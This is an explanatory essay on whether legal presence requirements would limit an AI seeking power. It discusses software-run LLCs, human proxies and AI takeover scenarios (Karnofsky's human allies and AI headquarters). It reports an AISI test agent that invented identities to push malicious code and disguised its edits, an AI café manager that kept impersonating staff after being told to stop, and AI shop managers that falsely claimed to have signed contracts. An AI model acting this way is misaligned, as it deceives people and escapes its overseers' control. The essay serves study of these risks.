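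### When an AI directs someone who owns property

Suppose an AI persuades Ben to buy a flat in his own name and follow its instructions about who lives there. It pays him from a cryptocurrency wallet it controls. The land registry lists Ben as the owner, and he passes the identity checks because he is who he claims to be. He may find it harder to explain where the money came from.

If a human friend had provided the money, a court might decide that Ben held the flat on trust for the friend. The AI has no legal personality, so it cannot make that claim or sue Ben if he changes the locks and stops answering its messages. His creditors may be able to take the flat, and his family can inherit it. If the AI used money belonging to its operator or a theft victim, that person may have a claim too.

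Ben isn't the AI's legal agent, because he has no principal. He personally owes the taxes and is responsible for the building's condition. The AI controls the flat only while it can pay, persuade or frighten him, but that could be a long time.

### When nobody stands behind an AI

*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) says that today's AI agents depend on a human who holds the legal identity, bank account or cryptographic keys. It argues that blockchains could remove this dependence, because software can generate its own keys and use them to receive and spend cryptocurrency without showing identification.

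In Xu's design, one AI could use a *smart contract*, a program that runs on a blockchain, to hire another AI to perform a computation. The first AI deposits the payment, the second submits a cryptographic proof that it has finished, and the program releases the money, so neither needs a court to enforce the deal.

This would work best when a computer can check the result. A smart contract can't detect whether a builder has mended a roof, so someone would have to report it. A land registry also won't accept a cryptographic key as an owner. An AI with no one behind it could therefore buy some services, but it couldn't own a registered house or appoint a legal agent to sell one. Anyone who signed a contract on its behalf would risk personal liability, because courts often hold the signer responsible when the supposed principal doesn't exist.

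Xu thinks an AI operating through a company or trust would still depend on human directors or beneficiaries. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, disagrees.

### A company with no human members

A *limited liability company*, or LLC, is an American form of business whose owners are called members. A private contract, the operating agreement, sets most of its internal rules. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, proposed an LLC with no members as a legal structure for autonomous software. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps, which Anna could follow like this:

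1. She registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company acts as a particular program decides.
3. She transfers the program's hardware and any relevant intellectual property to the company.
4. She withdraws, leaving the company with no members.

The company, not the program, would be the legal person. It would own property, make contracts and go to court, while the operating agreement gave legal effect to the program's decisions. The program could be simple, such as one that buys and resells cloud storage. It would need a way to hire a lawyer if someone sued the company, or Anna could put one on retainer before she left.

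#### Would a court accept it?

Matt Scherer, a legal scholar, objects mainly to the fourth step. According to Bayern, Scherer thinks a court would not let an LLC continue after its last member left. New York's statute, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". Scherer also thinks a court would reject the result as absurd.

Bayern replies that New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute lets an LLC survive without members in some circumstances. A model act used by several states allows 90 days without members by default, and he reads it as letting the operating agreement change that period. Virginia allows an LLC to start without members and sets no default time limit for replacing the last member. Even after dissolution, the company would continue through a winding-up period, which can last for years.

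These provisions show that an LLC can lack members for a time, but they are weaker evidence that legislators meant to allow this permanently. Bayern acknowledges that one purpose of the provisions was to allow "shelf" companies, which lawyers register in advance for future owners, and that these differ from a company that software runs indefinitely. His argument rests on his reading of the statutes, not on a court decision upholding such a company.

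He also asks who would bring the case. In his example, a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbours discover the arrangement eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. It is unclear what legal wrong the neighbours have suffered, or whether a court should return the house to the seller. This is a good reason to doubt that courts would quickly stop such companies, but it doesn't show that a court would side with the company in a dispute over its status.

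#### Members without control

Anna may not need to leave the company without members. She could set up two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and withdraw from both. Alternatively, she could appoint 1,000 strangers as members, require 990 of them to approve any change, and pay 20 to vote against everything. At most 980 could vote in favour, so the program would stay in control. She might achieve the same thing with four sympathetic friends and a rule requiring unanimity.

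A dishonest founder could name a false member. States generally don't collect operating agreements, so an outsider might never learn that software was making the decisions. Bayern adds that only one state needs to permit these structures, because for a company's internal affairs, other states normally apply the law of the state where it was formed.

According to Blycha and colleagues, Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, objects that such companies would let algorithms operate beyond the effective reach of regulation. Bayern answers that a state could still regulate, sue or dissolve these companies, and that legislators could change the statutes. That answer is less convincing for a company whose operating agreement is secret, since a regulator has to find it first.

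Software in control of an LLC would still need people for some tasks. To sell a house, the company would have to send a human to acknowledge the deed before a notary. To sue in federal court, it would need a lawyer. It could hire both people remotely, but a bank would probably ask who owned or controlled the company before opening an account.

### State laws against AI personhood

Idaho was the first state to ban legal personhood for AI, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, and its ban also covers animals and inanimate objects. Utah forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, according to AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024). The Regulatory Review reported in June 2026 that the Nonhuman Rights Project had challenged Utah's law, arguing that it breaches the separation of powers, and that the case was pending.

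Supporters of such laws often want to stop companies from blaming their software. The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill gave the example of a company blaming an AI for a self-driving car crash (Public Radio Tulsa, *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, 2026). A Kentucky legislator has proposed a law that would also prevent people from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

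A ban like Utah's may not prevent Bayern's arrangement, because a court could recognise the LLC as a legal person without recognising the software as one. Ohio's bill goes further. It would bar AI systems from managing companies and from owning property, according to the official summary, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025). An Ohio court would still have to decide whether these bans applied to an LLC formed in Virginia. Trau (2026) reported in November, in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, that Ohio was unlikely to pass any substantial AI regulation before its legislature's December deadline.

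### Companies that humans own and AI systems run

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new type of company, the *algorithmic corporation* or A-corp. Like Bayern's LLC, it could own property and make contracts while AI systems ran it, but it would need identifiable human owners, which Bayern's LLC would not.

In one example of the problem, a user asks a household AI to improve the internet connection. The AI makes seventeen copies of itself and consults systems from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the AI systems no longer exist, and the others deny responsibility.

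The owner of an A-corp would give the company's secure digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other AI systems. An act without the certificate would have no legal effect for the company. Investigators could therefore trace each certified act to the owners, who might be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

Arbel and colleagues also want the law to influence the AI systems directly. An AI needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, so they expect AI managers to avoid conduct that would make the company liable for damages. They predict that badly governed A-corps would lose their resources and disappear. These predictions rest on incentives and have not been tested on real A-corps. An AI planning to abandon its company, or one that could get resources illegally elsewhere, would have less reason to care about damages. The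 proposal also depends on preventing the theft of certificates.

Tracing acts to owners is the more straightforward benefit. But a certificate would show only that the company had authorised an act, and the owner might know nothing about it.

### When an AI directs a worker to commit a crime

Under civil law, a company must often pay for something that no individual chose. Criminal punishment without fault is less common. Most serious crimes require both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind, such as intention or knowledge.

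Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, asks what happens when an AI divides a crime into tasks and hires people to carry them out. In one example, an AI helps a user rob a bank by hiring one person to rent a van, another to drive it and a third to teach the user to pick locks. The three people hired might not know about the robbery.

Under the doctrine of *innocent agency*, if someone commits a crime through a person who lacks the necessary guilty mind, the law treats the one who arranged it as the perpetrator. In the old English case of *Saunders and Archer*, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she unknowingly passed it to their child, who died. The husband was guilty of murder, but the wife was not. US federal law similarly punishes anyone who wilfully causes another person to do something that would be a crime if the instigator did it directly.

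The would-be bank robber is therefore guilty even if he leaves all the planning to the AI. A worker who knows about the plan can be guilty too, even if no one can prosecute whoever gave the instructions. A worker who suspects a crime and deliberately avoids asking may also be guilty, because courts can treat wilful ignorance as knowledge.

#### Where innocent agency fails

The doctrine requires a guilty person who acts through the innocent worker. Suppose a user tells an AI to "make me lots of money", and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme through workers who think the business is genuine. Nobody can prosecute the AI, even though it planned the crime.

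| | The user wants the crime | The user wants something lawful |
|---|---|---|
| User | Guilty | Not guilty of a crime that requires intent |
| AI | Cannot be prosecuted | Cannot be prosecuted |
| Developer | Usually lacks intent | Usually lacks intent |
| Worker who doesn't know | Innocent | Innocent |
| Worker who knows | Can be guilty | Can be guilty |

Krook concludes too broadly that nobody is responsible if the user wants something lawful and the worker knows nothing. Some offences require only recklessness or negligence, and some require no guilty mind at all. A user who discovers the pyramid scheme and lets it continue can no longer claim ignorance. Victims may also be able to sue someone whom prosecutors cannot convict.

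Blycha and colleagues argue that a company cannot excuse itself by saying that its AI was unpredictable. Published incidents have shown AI agents exceeding their instructions, so a company should foresee that kind of harm even if it cannot foresee the details. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, may test developers' responsibility. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

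It is also unclear whether a user who wants one crime is guilty of a worse one that the AI commits. Krook relies on an English rule under which someone who joined in one crime could be guilty of another that he foresaw as possible. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *R v Jogee* (2016). Foresight is now only evidence of intent to help, so convicting the user would be harder than Krook suggests.

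Krook proposes closing the gap with strict liability, meaning liability without proof of a guilty mind, for users and workers who take commonly known risks. He would also punish users who knowingly bypass an AI's safety controls, and make developers liable for some public harms. Strict liability would give users a reason to supervise their AI systems, but it is harder to justify for a worker who was paid to rent a van and could not have found out why.

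### Who made the decision?

The law can usually identify a person or company to hold to a contract or deed, but it does much less to ensure that they made the decision. A supplier who deals with Anna's company needs to know whether Dina can sign. If every supplier also had to investigate whether she had thought about the terms, ordinary business would become very slow.

The same is true of automated trading. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2020 Singapore case in which a company had to accept the consequences of what its algorithm did, although no human had authorised or foreseen the particular trades. They argue that the people responsible for an AI cannot check each act as fast as it acts, and are held liable only afterwards. They have a reason to stress this problem because they are promoting their own registration system, but the problem already exists in any office where one employee signs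 hundreds of documents a day.

The threat of liability may make Dina read more carefully, especially if she could lose her job. Lawmakers who want a human to make the decision have to require that separately, as the seven American states with laws on insurance decisions have tried to do. Even then, a reviewer may approve whatever the AI recommends.

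## What happens when someone at a distance hires or deceives people to appear

An AI that manages a company can get a deed notarized or a safe opened if it finds a person to go. Criminals who work from another country can't appear in person either, and court records show how some of them dealt with this. There is less evidence about AI systems, and it comes from a jobs website, an incident during a cybersecurity test, some experiments on persuasion and a few small businesses.

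Some people help a distant stranger for money, some because they believe a lie about what they are doing, and some because they know who is asking and like the idea of helping. These reasons can overlap, as when a courier takes a fee for carrying a box without knowing that it holds a fraud victim's gold.

### Americans who kept laptops for North Korean workers

For several years, North Koreans have taken remote computing jobs at American companies under false names to earn money for their government. They can do the interviews and the work online. But employers often send new staff a laptop, so the workers need someone at an American address to receive it and keep it connected.

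According to court documents, a stranger contacted Christina Chapman on LinkedIn in 2020 and asked her to be a company's face in the United States. From her house in Arizona, she helped workers who used 68 stolen identities to get jobs at 309 American companies. The scheme brought in more than $17 million. In July 2025 a federal judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

The laptops were strong evidence against her. Investigators who searched the house in October 2023 found more than 90, with notes matching each to an employer and an identity. Someone in Arizona had to keep the hardware, even though a worker in Asia could delete messages and change names.

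In a federal case in Georgia, three American men pleaded guilty in November 2025 to letting overseas workers use their identities, and prosecutors said two of them had appeared in person for drug tests in the workers' place. Employers paid about $1.28 million in salaries under the scheme. One of the men, who was in the army at the time, received at least $51,397, and the other two received a few thousand dollars each.

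A testing clinic could have examined these men's driving licences closely and found nothing wrong, because the licences were real and the faces matched. The visit proved that a particular American had taken a drug test, but not that he was the person doing the job.

KnowBe4, an American company that trains staff to recognise cyberattacks, hired a software engineer in 2024 after four video interviews and a background check. The applicant had used a stolen identity and a photograph altered with AI, which these checks missed. His conduct exposed him soon after he was hired, when the company's security software detected malware on the laptop it had just sent him.

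These cases show that a message from a stranger can be enough to recruit someone who will help for years. But they involve only helpers and workers who got caught, and nobody knows how many people ignored a similar message, so we can't tell how many people a recruiter would need to approach. The recruiters were also humans backed by a government, so the cases are weak evidence about whether an AI could keep a helper loyal for that long.

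### Hiring strangers on RentAHuman

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, gives AI systems a more direct way to find people. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* describes it as a marketplace where AI agents hire humans for tasks such as making deliveries, taking photographs or attending events.

A founder claims on Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page that the site had 500,000 users and monthly revenue of $20,000 within two weeks, or about four cents per user. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that the platform was claiming more than 776,000 sign-ups by July. Registering takes little effort and commits nobody to a task, so these figures are better evidence of curiosity than of an available workforce.

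#### The February postings

In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 task postings publicly visible on 20 February. Many were for several workers, so the 303 postings offered 12,049 places in total. The median price was $25 per worker, excluding two joke postings at around a million dollars each.

Requesters made 99 of the postings through software channels and the other 204 through the ordinary website. A software channel doesn't prove that an AI was acting on its own, since a person can use one too. Some accounts behaved like machines: one posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds, and another asked workers to submit results to an address on the poster's own computer. But a simple script without AI could do both. Website postings could also have come from an AI, because an AI that operates a web browser would look like a human visitor.

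The site's own labels didn't help workers find out who was hiring them. Of the 303 postings, 300 were labelled "human", including all those that arrived through software. The remaining three were labelled "other" or "founder", so none was labelled as coming from an AI agent.

Most tasks could be done from anywhere, but a few required a worker to go somewhere. One account with a software connection posted a task to hand a particular item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another posting was for workers to find a named person in San Francisco and approach them in person. Mehta and Deshkumar also identified abusive postings, such as requests to open accounts in bulk or to pose as someone else in job interviews.

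Several of the study's figures conflict:

| What the study counts | One figure | Conflicting figure |
|---|---|---|
| Applications from workers | 50,953 | 29,953, adding up the channels |
| Work taken up | 295 of 303 postings wholly or partly filled | 0.8% of places filled, with 168 postings still open |
| On-site tasks | 14 | 8.3% of postings, which would be 25 |
| Abusive postings | 35 across six categories | 51 in a test of screening rules |

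The figure of 295 probably counts places rather than postings, because Mehta and Deshkumar say that 194 of the 295 came from nine postings. If so, 2.4% of places were filled, which is three times their other figure but still tiny. The 14 on-site tasks are 8.3% of the 168 open postings, so the percentage may refer only to open postings.

The low fill rate may leave out work that people did, because 35 of the 37 postings marked as completed recorded no filled places. One of the researchers tested this by applying for a task that involved following an Instagram page. He did what the posting asked and sent a screenshot, but the requester never accepted or paid him.

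#### A reporter looks for work

Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, tried to earn money on the site that same month. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, no bot contacted him even though he asked for only $5 an hour, so he began applying for tasks himself. He got no reply about one that offered $10 for listening to a podcast and posting about it.

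In *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (Ars Technica, 2026), an AI agent called Adi offered the writer $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, on behalf of an AI start-up. When he hesitated, Adi sent him ten messages in 24 hours and then emailed him, and its persistence put him off. According to the headline, he "didn't make a single cent".

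One reporter's experience over two days can't show how the site treats everyone, but it fits the February data, in which interested workers far outnumbered filled places. It also suggests that an AI may find a willing person and then lose him by handling him badly.

#### The May listings

By the end of May the site had more tasks that required physical action. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) had two people independently code every listing that his searches returned on 31 May, and a third settled disagreements. After he removed advertisements and other listings that offered no task, 779 remained, and 378 of them (48.5%) required some action in the physical world.

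This can't be compared with the 8.3% in February, because that study would have counted a task as remote if a worker could do it in any city, even if it involved going outside to photograph something.

The platforms' metadata linked 72 of the listings to an agent or bot. Three-quarters of these asked for physical action, compared with 44.7% of the listings with a human label. But the 72 came from only 20 display names, and 30 of the listings were for research fieldwork. YeckehZaare treats the difference as a hypothesis, partly because nobody verifies the labels.

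He focused mainly on how workers have to prove they have done a task. Photographs were the usual evidence of a physical act, and 37.1% of all listings required one. Another 30.9% required something that identified the worker, and 10.7% required evidence of the worker's location.

A requester who can't be there has to rely on a photograph, which is easy to fake. An AI that hired someone to take a parcel to a locked office might never learn whether the parcel arrived. It could check many legal acts more easily, because an official keeps a record of them. If it hired someone to get a deed recorded, for example, it could look up the deed in the county's files.

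By the time of the snapshot, requesters had cancelled 404 of the 779 listings, though a cancelled listing may still have served its purpose. Neither study followed a task from posting to payment. The studies show that software can advertise for someone's physical presence at a low price and that people will apply, but it is unknown how often anyone then goes to the requested location. Two rival sites had almost no listings, so demand for this kind of hiring still looks small.

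### Victims who hand gold to a courier

In courier fraud, a caller pretends to be from the government or a technical support team and tells someone their savings are in danger. The victim withdraws cash or buys gold, and a courier comes to the house to collect it for "safekeeping". The FBI warned about this in January 2024, after victims reported losses of more than $55 million between May and December 2023.

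The caller needs the victim to do most of the physical work. The victim goes to the bank, shows identification and answers the cashier's questions, sometimes with a false explanation supplied by the caller. Checking her identity and presence doesn't expose the fraud, because she is the real account holder, she is there in person, and she wants the money. Only asking why she wants it might expose the fraud, just as a notary's questions might reveal that a seller is under pressure.

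The courier is the weak point because he has to come to a place the victim knows. In Montgomery County, Maryland, a woman handed over gold bars worth about $789,000 before she went to the police. When the callers, who were far away, asked for more, detectives were ready, and in March 2024 they arrested the man who came to collect it.

A courier can also be deceived. In March 2024, an 81-year-old man in Ohio shot and killed an Uber driver who had come to his house to collect a package. Callers had threatened him and demanded money, and he thought she was one of them. Investigators said the criminals had booked her through the app and that she knew nothing about the fraud.

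The FBI's total covers only reported losses, so it leaves out victims who were too ashamed to complain. It also doesn't include the number of calls that failed, so the $55 million could come from a very persuasive script or from a very large number of calls. An AI could make the calls more cheaply, but it would still need to send someone to the victim's door.

### The Arup video call

The fraud against Arup, a British engineering firm, didn't require anyone to go anywhere. In early 2024 an employee in its Hong Kong office received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, about a confidential transaction. He suspected a trick until he joined a video call and saw and heard people he took to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues, but everyone else on the call was fake.

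He made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) to five Hong Kong bank accounts. He discovered the fraud when he checked with head office.

The police thought the criminals had prepared the video in advance from public footage, and that the figures on screen gave instructions without really conversing. So the call is weaker evidence about live deepfakes than people often assume. It is better evidence of how useful the employee's position was to the criminals. He was already authorized to make payments, so they only had to convince him to make them, much as the thieves who robbed Bybit got the approvers to sign.

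A rule that large payments need two people in one room might have stopped the Arup fraud, but so might a telephone call to a number the employee already had. He made a check of that kind only after the money had gone. Arup is also a single case that became famous because the fraud worked, and attempts that fail because staff hang up on a strange video call rarely make the news.

### An AI that invented people to get its code approved

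In July 2026, AI agents tried to deceive real people during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which created RepliBench. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had given seven models a cybersecurity challenge and run it 122 times. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

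That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. Volunteers called maintainers decide what goes into such a project, so the agent researched them, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent files and messages directly to people to get them or their AI coding tools to run something harmful.

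The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public was suspicious of it and opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. AISI learned of this on 28 July, when its security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped the test within about an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm but says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

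The agent could create false people because GitHub, where the project was hosted, does not require anything like NIST's identity proofing to open an account. But the reviewer judged the code and was not swayed by how many accounts supported it. His careful review gave the protection that people sometimes expect from a presence requirement, and he didn't need to see a passport or meet anyone.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive people, although an error in some of the instructions suggested that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. AISI cannot yet tell to what extent the agent thought it was acting in a fictional scenario. It also cautions that these few events happened under unusual conditions, so they don't show how often a commercially available model would do the same.

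The agent also did not ask anyone to travel. It sought an approval that the maintainer could give remotely, and it is unclear whether an agent this persistent would do better or worse at getting someone to attend an appointment. AISI's report is the main source for what happened. The institute declined an interview with Scientific American, but it intends to have the research organisation METR carry out an independent review.

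### What persuasion experiments measure

An AI doesn't have to lie to someone it can persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 written conversations.

In the first three, participants rated how much they agreed with a British policy, chatted with a persuader and rated it again. On a 100-point scale, the AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points more than debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. The debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for them, and the best could win prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

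Much of the AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. It averaged 294 words a message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to reply. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. An AI might lose much of this advantage on the telephone, because people can listen only so fast.

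#### Donations to Save the Children

The fourth experiment measured behavior. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after chatting with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional fundraisers, whose firm had raised £824,297 for the same charity. A third group talked about something unrelated.

People who had talked to a fundraiser gave about 7 pence more than the third group, and people who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more. That is a large relative difference, and because the participants gave up real money, it is better evidence of behaviour than an opinion rating.

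Donating this way is still very different from going to a notary. The donors gave part of a bonus they had just received to a well-known charity, without having to go anywhere. No one asked them to show identification or risk prosecution. They had also signed up for a paid study, whereas most people can close a chat with a stranger whenever they like.

The effect didn't last, either. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered participants another chance to donate about four and a half months later, they detected no effect from the AI or the fundraisers. The AI's effect on political opinions shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. Someone who agrees to sign a paper the next day may well turn up, but if the appointment is months away, the AI would probably have to keep talking to them.

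### Shops and events that AI systems run with human staff

Some people help an AI because they know it is an AI and find the idea interesting. In 2025, AI Village, a project that gives several AI agents a shared goal and lets the public watch, asked its agents to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. In June, 23 people came to a park in San Francisco, where a volunteer ran the event because the agents could not be there. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mentions this event.

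Also in 2025, Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in real businesses, supplied people to restock the shelves. The model found suppliers and set prices, but it lost money. It claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person, at the home address of the family in *The Simpsons*. It later promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, until staff pointed out that it couldn't.

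#### A store in San Francisco

Andon Labs went further in 2026 with a shop called Andon Market. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the company gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit.

Luna could spend the money, but humans had to take on the lease. The two founders told Good Morning America that they had signed it. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna claimed to have signed it itself. Luna also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan for a job in San Francisco.

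Luna's other hiring went better. It advertised for staff, interviewed applicants and hired two full-time workers to run the shop floor. Their legal employer was Andon Labs, which guaranteed their pay (Fortune, 2026). KTVU reports that Luna made mistakes with their schedules and placed large orders that the shop did not need.

#### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm that April with another AI manager, Mona. The company says Mona obtained permits, designed the menu, found suppliers and chose the staff (Euronews, 2026). Human baristas made and served the coffee.

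The staff also caught errors that someone standing in the kitchen would not have made. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones.

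Mona emailed the alcohol licensing department in the names of Andon Labs employees because it expected a human name to get a faster reply. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, Andon Labs told it to stop, and it did it again under a different colleague's name. Mona needed only a borrowed name because the emails didn't require anyone to appear in person.

The café was struggling financially in early May. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reported that it had made more than $5,700 in sales since mid-April and had less than $5,000 left of its original budget.

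These trials show that people will take a job after an AI has interviewed them and will carry out its reasonable instructions. But Andon Labs had already signed the lease in San Francisco and was the employer in both cities. Applicants who would work for a company with an AI as their manager might refuse to work for an AI with no company behind it.

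## Do these requirements constrain an AI that can only communicate?

The AI that ran a shop in San Francisco could rely on Andon Labs' founders to sign its lease. An AI with no company behind it would have had to find someone else to sign. The claim that this holds such an AI back has five steps:

1. Some acts needed to gain great power require a human body in a particular place.
2. An AI that can only communicate has no body.
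3. It therefore needs humans to cooperate.
4. Their cooperation is expensive, slow or likely to expose the AI.
5. Presence requirements therefore limit what the AI can do.

An AI would have great power if it controlled enough money, institutions or force that a government could no longer easily stop it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, considers whether millions of AI systems, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, could take over the world. He calls their lack of a body the "best possible counterargument", but he doubts this argument because AI systems could take control of robots and people already do a great deal for others they have never met.

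### Which acts of power need a body?

The table applies the four questions to the main acts covered so far.

| Act | Whose body must be there? | Will video do? | May another person stand in? | What follows if someone breaks the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving identity at NIST's Level 3 | The applicant's, at the provider's site | Only for the official | No | A credential issued by mistake works until someone revokes it |
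| Signing an English deed | The signer's and a witness's | No | Yes, under a power of attorney | The document is not a deed, but may count as a contract |
| Making an English will | The testator's and two witnesses' | No | Only to sign, in the testator's presence | The will is void |
| Having an American deed notarized | The signer's and the notary's | In most states | Yes, under a power of attorney | The deed may bind the parties but is hard to record |
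| Standing trial for a US federal felony | The defendant's | No | No | An appeals court can overturn a conviction |
| Voting in a public election | The voter's at a polling station; nobody's by post | No | Generally no | Officials may reject the ballot |
| Voting as a Delaware director | Nobody's | Yes | No | The decision may be invalid, but the company can often ratify it |
| Using the internet's root key | At least nine people's | Not normally | Yes, and staff can replace the outsiders in an emergency | The signature still works |

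The table omits many ways of gaining power because they involve no such formality. An AI would need no witness, notary or visit to rent servers, trade shares through a company's account, break into a network, publish propaganda or hire staff. The Bybit thieves apparently carried out their theft without going near a key. An AI that took over a general's account could also give orders to soldiers who are already in the right place.

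The formalities matter more to an AI that seeks legal backing than to one that plans to steal or use force. A registered title lets an owner call the police to remove intruders, and officials obey the winner of a valid election.

Power also depends on physical work, because people have to mine ore, repair cables and pour concrete whatever the law says. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated how many people an AI would need for this work. Lee accepted that an AI could one day run a society by directing people who wore cameras and earpieces, although he hoped they wouldn't put up with it. He guessed that it would need tens of millions of them, because the work is spread around the world and a mine in Chile, for example, needs workers there.

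Repealing every presence requirement would not change that number. An AI also would not have to recruit all those people to gain power, because most of them would probably keep going to work under a new owner or government. Some acts of power require a body, but the law accounts for only a small part of that need.

### Robots and human witnesses

An AI that can only communicate has no body, but future systems may not be limited to communication. Cotra thinks that within ten years, AI systems will more likely than not be able to sustain themselves without any human labour. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years. They disagree partly about whether software or hands limit today's humanoid robots.

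A better robot would help an AI repair a server, but the AI still couldn't legally witness a deed or vote. Legal presence requirements could therefore still constrain an AI that no longer depends on people for physical work.

### Karnofsky's human allies

Holden Karnofsky's 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, replies in detail to the claim that AI systems need bodies to be dangerous. He asks whether AI systems could defeat humanity, leaving aside whether they would want to. He assumes they are about as capable as humans but very numerous. He estimates that the computing power used to train one such system could run several hundred million copies for a year.

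These copies would need an "AI headquarters", property where humans couldn't easily shut them down. Karnofsky suggests they could recruit human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later. The allies would rent servers and buy property in their own names. Authorities could find this hard to detect because humans would officially own the headquarters.

He adds that an AI could take some of these steps without an ally. Customers generally don't have to appear in person to rent server time, and an AI could sign an agreement digitally and pay by bank transfer or cryptocurrency.

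Karnofsky is right about ownership, since land registries don't check whether a buyer is acting on someone else's instructions. One person can also own a building that houses millions of copies of an AI, so more copies don't require more owners. But an AI that wanted a million votes would need a million voters, since each person can vote only once.

Karnofsky's account is weaker on loyalty. He lists ways to recruit allies but gives no evidence about how long they would stay loyal, and the AI can't sue an ally who keeps the property for himself. Some of the Americans who kept laptops for North Korean workers did so for years, but their recruiters were human.

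### What Karnofsky's critics claim

Lee answered Karnofsky in the comments on an essay in his newsletter, Understanding AI. He imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers, and asked how it would build an army. Lee argued that a large factory needs a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and that local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The factory's workers would realise what they were making, and some would tell the government. Building on a remote island would require ports and an airport first, and somebody would notice the deliveries. Small workshops could make light weapons, but not the heavy equipment needed for a global war.

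Only the meeting with officials resembles a presence requirement, and a human ally could attend it as chief executive. Lee argued more convincingly that a large physical project has too many witnesses to stay secret. That argument applies less to other methods on Karnofsky's list, such as biological weapons or taking over other people's computers, which might need far fewer workers. Lee also acknowledged that a more intelligent AI might think of something he couldn't.

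One reader replied that an AI might not have to recruit anyone, because if it took over the software in an Amazon warehouse, the staff would follow its instructions on what to pack and ship. Lee thought this was a good example but couldn't see how it would lead to control of the world. He preferred to keep AI out of weapons and essential infrastructure, which would limit its power more directly than any rule about signatures.

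In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which they define as the ability to change its environment. They think people can stop very capable systems from becoming very powerful. They expect AI to take decades to spread because organisations have to change how they work. In August 2024, for example, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

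That figure is two years old and measures how quickly people choose to use AI. A cautious hospital can refuse to buy a diagnostic system, but an AI acting secretly doesn't wait for the hospital's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor's analysis also excludes military AI, which leaves out some of the most direct routes to power.

One of their predictions does apply to human allies. They expect AI won't do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. The experiment in which an AI raised more for charity than professional fundraisers doesn't refute that prediction, because people often give to charity willingly. But an AI could recruit people for errands that seem to be in their interests, such as delivering a parcel for a fair price.

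Rinehart, writing about the economy, cites a Rhode Island rule that grocery stores must staff at least one checkout for every three self-checkouts in operation. The rule could slow a supermarket that wants to replace its cashiers, but it wouldn't stop an AI with a willing human ally from buying the supermarket. None of these critics argues that requiring a witness or a notary would defeat a hostile AI.

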